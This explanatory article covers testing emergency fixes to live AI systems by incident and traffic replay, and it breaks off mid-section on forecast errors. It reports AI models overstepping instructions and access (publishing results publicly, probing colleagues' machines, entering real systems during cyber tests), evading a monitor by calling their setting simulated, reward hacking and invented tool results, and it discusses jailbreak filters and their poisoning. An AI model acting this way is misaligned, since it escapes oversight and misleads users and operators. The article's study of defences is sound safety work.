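# Testing emergency fixes to live AI systems in simulation before release

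## What an emergency fix is and how it can go wrong

An emergency fix is a change that the operator of a live AI system makes to stop a current or imminent harm, under pressure to skip some of the usual testing. The system may be a chatbot, a driverless taxi, or an agent, which is a language model that uses software tools to do things such as send emails or pay out money. The operator can first test the change in a simulator, which is any test environment that stands in for users, tools, traffic or the physical world so that the changed system can run without real consequences. The changed version being tested is called the candidate.

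AI safety research has paid more attention to prevention than to emergencies. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, criticize this imbalance in work on agents and propose a cycle of detecting an incident, containing it, recovering from it and preventing it from happening again. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, had already adapted a similar cycle from cybersecurity for developers of the most capable models. An operator can respond quickly and still not know whether the change will do what they hope.

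### Holding measures, fixes and repairs

In a hypothetical case, an online shop has an AI support agent that can look up orders and pay refunds. The shop refunds any purchase within 30 days of delivery, and only faulty goods after that. One Saturday, the agent starts refunding customers who changed their minds after the 30 days had passed.

The shop can withdraw the agent's access to the refund tool within minutes and have staff handle refunds by hand. This is a holding measure, a quick restriction that limits harm while engineers prepare a fix. That afternoon, an engineer makes the emergency fix by adding a line to the agent's instructions that forbids refunds more than 30 days after delivery. The lasting repair might come weeks later, when the shop moves the eligibility check out of the language model and into ordinary code that looks up the delivery date and any fault report before a refund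 is paid.

Software engineers make a related distinction between mitigation and resolution. Chapman (2026), in *The fix-forward trap*, defines mitigation as stopping the impact on customers, and resolution as fixing the underlying problem so that it does not happen again. Withdrawing the refund tool mitigates the problem but does not resolve it. An emergency fix is harder to classify. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, would count it as a mitigation, because she includes any action that reduces the damage. But she recommends generic mitigations above all, such as blocking a troublesome user, running with fewer features, or rollback (returning a live system to an earlier version or configuration). Engineers can use these without fully understanding the fault. An emergency fix, by contrast, usually relies on a theory of the cause formed in a hurry, and it may do nothing if that theory is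 wrong.

The main reason to roll back before working on a fix is that the fix can take much longer than the team expects. Chapman describes teams whose fix is "almost ready" after thirty minutes, and again after sixty and ninety, while customers are still affected by a fault that a rollback would have ended in ten or fifteen. He concedes that going straight to the fix is faster when the diagnosis is right and the release goes smoothly. His evidence comes from conventional software outages, but the argument also applies to language models, because their faults are if anything harder to diagnose.

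O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model can break the applications that customers have built on it and, in some industries, could lead to deaths. They therefore propose milder restrictions, such as blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, filtering outputs, and limiting the tools a model can use. All of these require the developer to control access to the model, so they are largely unenforceable when anyone can download its weights.

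### What the operator can change

An AI system has many adjustable parts besides the model itself. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists prompts, safety policies, filters, stored memories, model versions, tool permissions and data sources among those a fix may change. The system prompt is often the quickest to rewrite. It contains the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation, which users normally do not see.

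| What changes | In the refund case | Usual time to go live | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input or output filter | Stop replies that promise a refund on an old order | Minutes to hours for a pattern rule; days to weeks for a trained classifier | Immediate if the old version is still loaded |
| System prompt | Add a line about the 30-day limit | Minutes to a day | Restore the old text |
| Configuration or routing | Send refund requests to staff | Minutes | Switch back |
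| Tool permissions | Withdraw the refund tool or cap the amount | Minutes | Restore access, then clear the backlog |
| Monitor | Pause any session that attempts a large refund | Hours for a new threshold; days to weeks for a new monitor | Easy |
| Model version | Return to last month's model | Minutes to a day or so, if the old version is ready to run | Easy while both versions remain available |
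| Retraining | Train the model on correct refund decisions | Days to months | Return to the earlier model |

These times are rough, and those for settings and permissions are based more on ordinary operating practice than on published measurements. The times in the filter row have better support. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco updates the filters that guard its customers' language models. Engineers run a new pattern rule on a large store of past prompts, try it in a staging environment and then release it gradually, keeping earlier versions so they can revert instantly. Retrained detection models take longer, from several days to weeks, because retraining can unexpectedly change what they block. Retraining the language model that these classifiers guard is usually a larger job.

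An operator can combine several changes. In April 2025, OpenAI used a new system prompt as a temporary workaround while it rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering (Willison, 2025).

Only the software change is easy to undo. Restoring last week's prompt does not recover money that the agent paid out on Saturday. A new prompt also does not clear the agent's memory. If the agent keeps notes between conversations and has recorded that the shop refunds on request, that note remains after the fix, and the operator has to find and quarantine it separately.

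### The two questions every check must answer

Does the fix stop the fault? And does it cause a regression, meaning that something that worked before the fix fails after it?

Suppose the shop's engineer runs the candidate on Saturday's conversations and it refuses every wrong refund. Then a customer writes in about a kettle that stopped working in its third month. She is entitled to a refund, but the candidate refuses because the new line forbids refunds after 30 days and makes no exception for faulty goods. Before release, the engineer needs to know both whether the candidate fixes the fault and whether it causes regressions, because an agent that refused everybody would do equally well on Saturday's conversations, and the unrepaired agent would show no regressions.

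The prompt line could also fail at its main job. A customer might claim that the parcel came yesterday, and the agent might accept this without looking up the delivery date. A test on Saturday's conversations will not reveal this failure if no customer tried it that day.

Fixes to real systems can cause new faults, even without the haste of an emergency. In spring 2026, Anthropic made a routine change to Claude Code, its programming agent, to reduce a cost. InfoQ (2026) reports that the change introduced a bug that cleared the model's record of its own reasoning at every turn, instead of only once after an idle period.

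### Why a language model is harder to check than ordinary code

After fixing a conventional function, a programmer can usually run it on the input that broke it and compare the output with the correct one. If they match, the function works for that input and will keep working. This test is less reliable for language models, partly because their outputs vary. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, normally picking each one at random from a range of likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which should make its answers repeatable.

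In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large open model gave 80 different answers when sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The differences come from rounding. Computers hold numbers to limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can alter the order of the additions. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical, though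 in a separate speed test an improved version of their fix took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed does not remove this effect, because a seed controls only the random choice of tokens. A shop that rents its model from a provider usually cannot control batching. One correct refusal is therefore weak evidence that the refund fix works, since the same conversation might end in a payment on the next run. Even perfect repeatability would be of limited help, because the next customer will phrase the request differently.

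A small change of wording can also affect unrelated requests, because the model processes the whole prompt together. Instructions under a heading such as "Refunds" can still influence answers on other subjects. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tried five versions of a prompt on two small open models, with 30 test cases for each task. Adding some general rules raised one model's score for extracting data in a strict format from 4 out of 30 to 22, but cut its score for answering from supplied documents, with citations, from 26 to 9. On the other model, the document score rose slightly, from 19 to 22. The fall from 26 to 9 is too large to put down to chance, but these models are far weaker than current commercial ones, and Commey ran each case only once.

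*Instruction Bleed* (Lin and Liu, 2026) tested a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in an agent that scores how well a candidate's background fits a job. Adding one irrelevant job category to a shared file of rules raised the average score by 0.17 on a five-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.31), but no recommendation changed. Adding 200 lines about evaluating recipes and reformatting the prompt each had no detectable effect. The experiment is modest evidence for leakage into distant parts of a prompt, because it covered only 12 job descriptions and Lin and Liu chose the score that depended most directly on the table they had edited. An operator has reason to check for side effects after every edit, but these two studies don't show how common serious ones are in current systems.

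When something does break, there is often no error message. A conventional program may crash or log a fault, but the support agent that refuses the kettle refund does so in polite, fluent English, and the shop's records show a conversation that ended normally. Anthropic had this problem in April 2026 with another ordinary release, a system prompt line that told Claude Code to keep its messages short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression, according to InfoQ, but broader tests afterwards found a 3 per cent drop in quality, and the company removed the line after four days. Anthropic said that complaints about this and two other faulty changes were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and that its own tests did not initially reproduce the faults. The Decoder reports that every change to the system prompt must now pass a broad set of tests specific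 to each model.

Testers have stopped requiring exact matches. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that the operator keep a frozen set of important cases and past failures, rerun it after every change, and look for broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weakened refusal. When there are many outputs to judge, a grader, which is a model or program, labels each one as acceptable or not.

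How the labels are combined also matters, because one failure among hundreds may be chance and an overall average can hide a serious fault. *CASPER* (2026) takes up an earlier proposal to judge the system on slices, which are groups of similar cases on which it should do uniformly well or badly. If late claims for faulty goods make up 2 per cent of the shop's refund requests and the candidate wrongly refuses all of them, its overall score falls by only two points, but its score on that slice falls to zero.

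Engineers may also be tempted to change several things at once in an emergency. *AI Assurance* (2026) advises against changing the prompt and the model together, because different models interpret the same instructions differently, and calls for retesting every prompt whenever the model changes. This includes rolling back to an older version, which may never have run with the current prompt.

### The kinds of simulator and the order of work

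The simplest simulator for the shop is an incident replay, which runs the candidate in reconstructions of situations where the old version failed. A traffic replay runs the candidate on a representative sample of past real inputs so the operator can examine its responses. Once the candidate answers differently from the old version, the recorded messages that follow stop making sense. A simulated user, which is a language model that plays the person talking to the system, can then continue the conversation. A tool simulator is a program or model that answers the system's tool calls in place of the real service, so the agent can "pay" a refund without moving money. For robotaxis, a driving simulator supplies a virtual road and the other traffic on it.

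The reliability of a simulated test depends on the simulator's fidelity, or how closely it reproduces the conditions and results of live use. Advanced models are also harder to test because they may recognise that they are in a test and behave differently, which is called evaluation awareness.

The usual order is to hold, reproduce, fix, test, release in stages and watch. The shop withdraws the refund tool, then reruns Saturday's conversations with the old version until it pays wrong refunds again, because a test that the old version passes cannot show that the new one is better. The engineer waits until then to write the new line and test the candidate on both questions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes much the same sequence. After a long-running model misbehaved in internal use that year, the company paused access, built new tests from the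 failures, and changed the model and its monitoring before restoring limited access.

Teams usually begin with a canary release, which applies the change to a small share of live traffic and compares the results with the rest. The shop might let the repaired agent handle one refund request in twenty and leave the others to staff. It would then check the payments for wrong refunds and read a sample of the refusals for valid claims, such as one from a customer with a broken kettle.

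## Replaying the incident against the fix

Incident replay is usually the first test of an emergency fix, because the operator already has the material for it. In the refund case, the engineer saves everything the old agent was given on Saturday, reproduces the failure, changes one thing, and runs both versions on the same cases. A colleague then tests the candidate fix on variants of the incident that the engineer has not seen.

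### Making the old version fail again

To replay Saturday's incident, the engineer needs the customers' messages and the agent's system prompt, model version, temperature setting and any notes in its memory, along with whatever the order system returned when the agent looked up a delivery date. If the agent counts days from today, an order that was 29 days old on Saturday is 31 days old on Monday, and a correct refund looks wrong. The engineer therefore has to set the clock back and have a tool simulator return Saturday's order records. The simulator also has to offer the refund tool that the shop withdrew, because without it the old agent can't pay anyone and will appear to be fixed.

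Small differences of this kind can hide a bug completely. The Claude Code bug that wiped the model's record of its own reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two further obstacles: an unrelated experiment running on the company's internal servers, and a separate change to how the program displayed the model's reasoning that suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact version customers get.

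Once the old agent has failed again, the engineer needs to know how often it fails. Suppose it issues a wrong refund in one out of 20 runs of the same conversation. It would then get through ten runs without a mistake about 60 per cent of the time, so ten clean runs from the candidate would be very weak evidence that the fix works. If the old agent issues the wrong refund in 18 runs out of 20, ten clean runs are strong evidence.

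The original incident is only one run, and its outcome may have been lucky. In September 2026, Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet. In one incident, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped. When the researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5.5 per cent of the time. The shop should likewise replay some of the conversations in which its agent correctly refused on Saturday, because a few of them may have been near misses.

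### Finding the faulty instruction

If the engineer changes the prompt, the model and a filter together and the wrong refunds stop, nobody will know which change mattered or which can safely be removed later. The alternative is to change one thing at a time. In an ablation, engineers remove part of a system to find out what it was doing. System prompts suit this method well because removing a line takes seconds.

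xAI used ablations on its chatbot Grok in July 2025, after Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update late on 7 July had brought a set of discarded instructions back into use, and they stayed live for 16 hours before the company temporarily disabled the chatbot. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI traced the behaviour to three lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". One line told Grok that it was not afraid to offend the politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

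xAI blamed the instruction about tone in that prompt in particular for making Grok go along with hateful threads. Most people looking for the cause by reading the prompt would have picked the line about giving offence, since the other two look harmless. That is a good argument for testing prompts rather than just reading them, but the evidence is thin. xAI didn't publish failure rates with and without each line, or explain whether it had removed the lines one at a time or in groups.

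Instructions interact, so removing a single line can give a misleading result. If either of two lines is enough to cause the fault, removing one leaves the fault in place and makes that line look harmless. If the fault needs both lines, removing either one fixes it, and each looks like the sole cause. Anthropic found a case similar to the second when it removed lines from the Claude Code prompt one after another and measured the effect. The line it withdrew had limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final reply. Anthropic attributes the loss of quality to that line in combination with other changes to the prompt.

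A prompt of 20 lines has more than a million combinations of lines, too many to test. It is quicker to remove half the lines, see whether the fault persists, and keep halving whichever part still produces it. This works when a single line causes the fault. If halving doesn't isolate the cause, the engineer can add the suspect lines to an otherwise clean prompt, first one at a time and then in pairs.

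A team can identify the faulty lines in a prompt and still reintroduce them later. The Decoder reports that on 15 July, a week after the incident, xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed "politically incorrect" answers. A team that keeps the conversations from an incident can rerun them against any old prompt before restoring it.

### Comparing the two versions

The most detailed published procedure for this comparison comes from ordinary maintenance. *Inventory-Grounded Policy-Level Optimization for Training-Free AI Search* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping-search assistant at Huawei that follows short written guidelines. When searches fail, a language model proposes a patch that adds, revises, merges or deletes guidelines. Each patch goes through a replay before it reaches customers.

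The replay uses target queries, which are the failures that prompted the patch, and background queries, which the current version already handled well. The system runs each query under both the current and the patched guidelines, with the same random seed for both to reduce chance differences, and repeats the pair with up to three seeds. A grader then compares the two results and records a win for the patch, a loss, or "uncertain". A fixed set of 545 labelled queries also measures precision (the share of displayed items that are right), recall (the share of right items that the system displays), and F1, which combines the two.

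| Check | Requirement over three seeds | Limit for any one seed |
|---|---|---|
| Each target query | More wins than losses, at most one uncertain | None |
| Losses on background queries | At most 2% | At most 4% |
| Uncertain results on background queries | At most 5% | At most 10% |
| Fall in precision or recall | At most 0.5 points | At most 1 point |
| Fall in F1 | At most 0.3 points | At most 0.6 points |

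Each target query must pass separately, so a very good fix for one failure cannot make up for another that the patch leaves unfixed. Limits on individual seeds keep the average from hiding one very bad run. The system can reject a patch as soon as the patch can no longer pass, but it accepts one only after all three seeds are complete. An operator in a hurry could use the same rule with no downside.

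The system also tests the patches that passed individually in combination. It ranks them, adds them one by one, and reruns the checks after each addition, removing the newest patch if the combination fails. The shop could easily need these combined tests. One new line might tell its agent to refund faulty goods of any age, and another might tell it to stop asking customers for photographs. Each could be reasonable alone, but with both in place, anyone can get a refund by claiming an old purchase is faulty.

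Over 31 days in May and June 2026, Zhou and colleagues put 83 patches through this process in nine overnight batches and accepted 45. A batch took a median of 2.2 hours and about 10,800 language model calls. No person approved the patches individually. A later audit found that four of the accepted patches corrected guidelines already in the store, one of which was out of date and three of which were too broad.

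These were routine updates, and the method would have a few weaknesses in an emergency. Two hours is quick enough for many incidents, but only if the labelled queries already exist, and the shop will not have 545 of them on a Saturday afternoon. The test on target queries is also lenient. A patch passes with two wins and a loss, so if the grader picked winners at random, a useless patch would pass any one target query half the time. A win shows only that the new answer was better than the old one. In the refund case, the candidate might win by politely explaining the 30-day rule and then paying the refund anyway. The shop also needs an absolute standard, which for Saturday's conversations is that no money goes out.

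### Replaying an agent that works for hours

Long-running agents are harder to replay than chatbots because each action changes the files and services the agent has to work with next. OpenAI had this difficulty with a long-running internal model. OpenAI paused access to the model in 2026 after failures that its existing tests had missed. The model published the results of one experiment in a public code repository, although it had been told to post them only to Slack. On another task, it tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately.

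OpenAI built new tests from these failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. Earlier controls had judged one action at a time, so OpenAI also built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. The company also gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. To evaluate the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. OpenAI reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. It restored limited access and reported on 20 July, several weeks later, that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

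It is hard to judge how strong this evidence is because OpenAI does not give the number of environments, the share of bad actions caught before or after, or any outside check on the severity ratings. Its examples of "low-severity" misses are debatable. In one, the model explored other machines without good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on that machine, and did no damage only because the command timed out. A grader would call this minor based on the outcome, but might not based on what the model attempted. Actions in a simulator have no real consequences, so the people running a replay have to grade the attempt, and they should write down how they will do so before they see the results.

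OpenAI notes in a footnote that the model will not necessarily repeat the misaligned action, because its behaviour is partly random and the rebuilt environment is imperfect. If the model behaves well in a run, that run doesn't test whether the monitor can catch misaligned actions.

A monitor can be tested on the recorded actions from an incident, which do not vary. Anthropic did this with transcripts from three of its cybersecurity incidents. A classifier that normally screens Claude Code's actions would have blocked 66 per cent of the actions in one incident, 55 per cent in another and 7 per cent in the third. A second monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions in the first incident. The model involved, Claude Mythos 5, had kept describing its surroundings as simulated, which seems to have misled the monitor. When the researchers removed the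 model's reasoning and left only its actions, their results and the users' messages, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

A recording cannot show what a model would do after a block. Testing that requires letting the model continue from some point in the transcript, and the choice of starting point affects the result. Anthropic restarted several models just before the harmful step in each transcript and let them take a single turn. On Mythos 5's own transcript, Mythos 5 refrained from the harmful step about 23 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 refrained every time. On the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never refrained. If Anthropic had replayed only the first incident, changing the model would have looked like a complete fix. The company also warns that the newer models took only one turn, continuing a course of action that another model had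 begun, so these rates are a poor guide to how they would behave from the start.

Starting a replay too soon after a new instruction makes the fix look more effective than it is. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task immediately before the harmful step, it stopped in 90 per cent of replays. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and that step, it stopped in 40 per cent. The shop's engineer would make the same mistake by testing the new refund line only on short conversations in which the customer asks for money in the first message. At least some replays should cover a long exchange from start to finish.

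### Fixes that fit only the recorded cases

A candidate fix can pass every replay and still have the fault. Suppose all of Saturday's customers wrote that they had changed their minds, and the new prompt line tells the agent to refuse anyone who changes their mind after 30 days. The agent handles every replayed request correctly, but on Sunday it refunds a customer who writes that a jacket he bought in the spring doesn't suit him. The engineer has fitted the fix to the wording of the record rather than the shop's rule. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, and it is the main weakness of incident replay.

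Testing repeated attempts at a fix makes it more likely that an ineffective one will pass by chance, even when the engineer is careful. Suppose a test runs five conversations once each, and the engineer tries ten alternative prompt lines, each of which leaves the agent with a 50 per cent chance of passing any given conversation. Each line has a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five. The chance that at least one of the ten passes is about 27 per cent, and the engineer will naturally release that one.

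The usual remedy is to hold back some cases that were not used to make the fix. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) did this systematically in *Rapid Response*, an early study of emergency-style fixes for language models. They looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful material it normally refuses to give, and assumed that a developer had seen just one successful example of each of six types of attack. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, and the researchers retrained an input filter on them. They then tested the filter on new attacks of the same six types, and separately on altered versions of each type that it had not been trained on.

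Retraining cut the success rate of the familiar attacks by an average of 99.6 per cent and that of the altered ones by 93.6 per cent. A test confined to familiar attacks would have missed this gap. Pattern rules, which block text that matches a written template, did nearly as well as retraining on familiar attacks but lost much more of their effect on altered ones. They therefore especially need testing on unseen variants, and an operator with little time is likely to choose one.

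After retraining without the imitations, attacks of both kinds together still succeeded about 12 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.3 per cent after retraining with the full number. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, though Peng and colleagues point out that they had trained it on harmless requests from the same collection they used to measure this. They also limit their claims to faults that do little damage each time they occur. A fix that depends on having seen a harmful answer comes too late if a single one could be disastrous.

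*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) reports that another defence held up against types of attack outside its training, but how well it generalised depended on which attacks it was trained on. *Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that an attacker who can plant examples in a filter's training data can make it fail badly in a chosen subject area. An operator who automatically retrains a filter on reported incidents should therefore check where the reports came from.

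*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that Anthropic built in response to its incidents. It blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic later reported that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents, which is reassuring but expected, since it had built them with those incidents in mind. The Claude Code classifier, which had a different purpose, would have stopped two of the three incidents. The comparison is small, but that lower figure may be a better guide to how an existing monitor will handle the next unfamiliar fault.

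Anthropic also rebuilt the situation as new simulated exercises, which ran from scratch instead of continuing a recorded transcript. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, against 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, so the newer models' improvement carried over to cases that did not begin from a recording. The absolute rates are much less certain, because the program that ran the exercises was set up to provoke bad behaviour, and the two newer models did serious harm only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Anthropic has also studied how easily test transcripts can be told apart from real use, a check that would suit any rebuilt incident.

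For the shop, a small set of held-out variants could still be useful. A colleague who has not read the new prompt line might write 30 conversations that vary the customer's reason, the language, the length of the chat and the age of the order, with several orders at exactly 30 and 31 days. Some customers should give a false delivery date, and some should have broken kettles. The colleague records the right decision for each conversation before anyone runs the candidate fix. If the candidate fails and the engineer rewrites the line after reading the failures, the new line has been fitted to those conversations, so testing it requires new ones. A language model can write them in minutes, but if the same model generated the training examples, the variants will tend to share their pattern.

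No set of variants covers failures its authors did not think of. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A ready-made test is unlikely to fill the gap, because some faults are too rare or too new for any benchmark to exist, as Anthropic notes in an August 2026 account of using Claude to devise fixes for alignment failures. People who profit from a fault will also look for whatever the fix left open. For example, a customer who learned on Saturday that the agent pays late refunds has good reason to try a different story on Sunday.

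Held-out cases also go out of date. Zhou and colleagues froze their guidelines and tested them on 3,000 later queries against a product catalogue from four weeks on. When nothing in the catalogue matched the request, the system offered an unsuitable item 13.3 per cent of the time if the relevant products had not changed and 23.1 per cent if they had. Some of that difference may be because the changed products were harder to search for anyway. Even so, if the shop extends its refund period to 60 days for Christmas, the engineer will have to correct the expected answers in the replay set before running it again.

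## Replaying ordinary traffic to find what the fix breaks

An incident replay consists mostly of cases that went wrong, so it is unlikely to show whether the fix damages cases that used to go right. For example, Saturday's wrong refunds include no customer with a broken kettle, because the old agent would have refunded her correctly. To catch such damage, the engineer needs a traffic replay of ordinary customer messages, including ones unrelated to refunds.

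OpenAI published a well-documented version of this idea, called Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. It built the method to forecast how a new model would behave after a planned release. The evidence therefore concerns replacing one model with another, and applying it to an emergency fix that adds one line to a prompt takes some inference.

### From old conversations to a forecast

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes a five-step method that starts with recent conversations between users and the current model. The team picks user messages uniformly at random and keeps each conversation only up to and including the chosen message. The candidate then writes the next reply to each of these openings, or prefixes, in a test environment that resembles the live service as closely as possible.

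Next, an automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the team's list. The team adds any new kinds to the list, settles the wording of a grader for each kind, and measures how often each grader flags a reply, which gives the forecast rates. Finally, after release, the team runs the same graders on the new model's live replies and compares the resulting rates with the forecast.

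In the shop, one prefix might hold three messages. A customer asks for a refund, the agent asks for her order number, and she gives it and adds that the kettle stopped working in its third month. The candidate then writes the fourth message.

Call the old version Y, the candidate X and a kind of misbehaviour c. The predicted rate, r_c(X→Y), is the share of X's replies that the grader for c flags when the prefixes come from Y's traffic:

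r_c(X→Y) = Pr(grader c flags a), where h is a random prefix from Y's traffic and a is X's reply to h

The forecast is that r_c(X), the rate once X is live, will equal r_c(X→Y). If X replies to 200,000 of Y's prefixes and the harassment grader flags 12 of the replies, the forecast is 6 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues adjust this slightly, adding a half to the number of flagged replies and one to the total replies, so that a count of zero does not give a forecast of zero.

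The same graders produce both the forecast and the later check, so a grader that misses half of all harassment will do so both times, and the forecast will still look accurate. OpenAI had validated its graders separately for earlier releases. An engineer who writes a grader for "refused a valid refund" during an incident has no such validation, and should at least compare the grader's labels with a colleague's on a few dozen replies.

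### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, drawn from deployments of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. The study included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business customers, the coding product and any conversation with an attached file.

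For GPT-5.4, the team tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern what the model says, such as hateful or sexual content, and nine concern misaligned conduct, such as claiming to have finished work it has not done. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its first predictions on 6 March 2026, before release, then improved the simulator and registered new ones on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

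The simplest check on a forecast is whether it correctly predicts that a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI usually tests for disallowed content with "challenging prompts", which are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Nine categories have such a test, giving 27 predictions over three releases. In 13 of the 27, the live rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, while the challenging prompts did so in 7, about the same as random guessing.

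Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts were in the extremism category, where successive models had scored perfectly, so the test gave no direction. An incident replay is a similar collection of challenging cases. It can show whether a known failure is gone, but the engineer should not use it to estimate how the agent will treat customers in general.

The 12-to-7 result somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because nobody knows before a release which categories will change a lot. Over all 27 predictions, the result was 20 to 16.

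Williams and colleagues also compared the sizes of the predicted and live rates. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some of these behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any method that predicted rare extremist content and common invented facts would correlate well.

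A harder test is to beat the assumption that nothing will change. For each GPT-5.4 category, the researchers scored two forecasts, the simulated rate and GPT-5.2's live rate, by how surprising they made the outcome. If the graders flag K of N live replies and the forecast was p, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

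An earlier version of this analysis was more favorable to the simulation, which did better in 12 of 20 categories (p = 0.20). The team then found that someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the "no change" forecast look much worse than it was. They also corrected an error in the challenging-prompt estimates, and the simulation then beat those estimates in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers say this result should not count as confirmatory because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

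These are seven of the 20 categories, with all rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Simulated forecast for GPT-5.4 | Live rate of GPT-5.2 | Live rate of GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
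| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 339.0 | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning indicates is false | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the rate of invented tool results more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. In the last three rows, assuming no change would have been more accurate than using the simulation. Overall, the simulated rate was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9.

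An emergency fix should leave most behaviour unchanged, so a prediction of "no change" should be even harder to beat for such a fix. If the shop keeps decent records, the engineer already has a good estimate of how often the old agent wrongly refuses a refund or gets a delivery date wrong. The replay is useful for finding the one or two rates that the fix has changed a lot.

### Why one fault was easy to find and hard to count

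Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns behavior that earns credit in training without doing what the trainers wanted.

When the team later ran its audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, calculator hacking turned up, so the audit would have exposed it before release. For this to work, the old conversations only had to contain requests that could prompt calculator hacking, not examples of it. Ordinary traffic is useful for checking a fix mainly because the engineer doesn't have to think of the request that reveals a problem in advance, provided that a user has recently sent one like it.

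Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was fairly easy to find, though, because it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the test. It was also the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in these deployments, so they couldn't test the audit's sensitivity on anything else.

The worst forecast of all was for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, with a predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies and a live rate of 35.2, about 21 times as high. A few clear examples are enough to discover a behaviour, but the simulator must provoke it as often as real use does to estimate its rate well. If the simulated rate is far too low, an audit can also fail to discover the behaviour. At 1.7 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain three or four cases. In planning their search of live GPT-5.4 traffic, Williams and colleagues assumed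 that an audit would reliably notice a new behaviour once it had appeared ten times, so the audit might well have missed calculator hacking if it had been new in GPT-5.4.

### Separating simulator error from changed traffic

A forecast can fail because users of the new model write different things from users of the old one, or because the test environment differs from the live service. The researchers separated the two by running GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on prefixes from its own traffic. That gave them three rates for each behaviour: GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's prefixes (the forecast), GPT-5.4 on its own prefixes, and GPT-5.4 live. Leaving out the subscript c, the total error splits into two factors:

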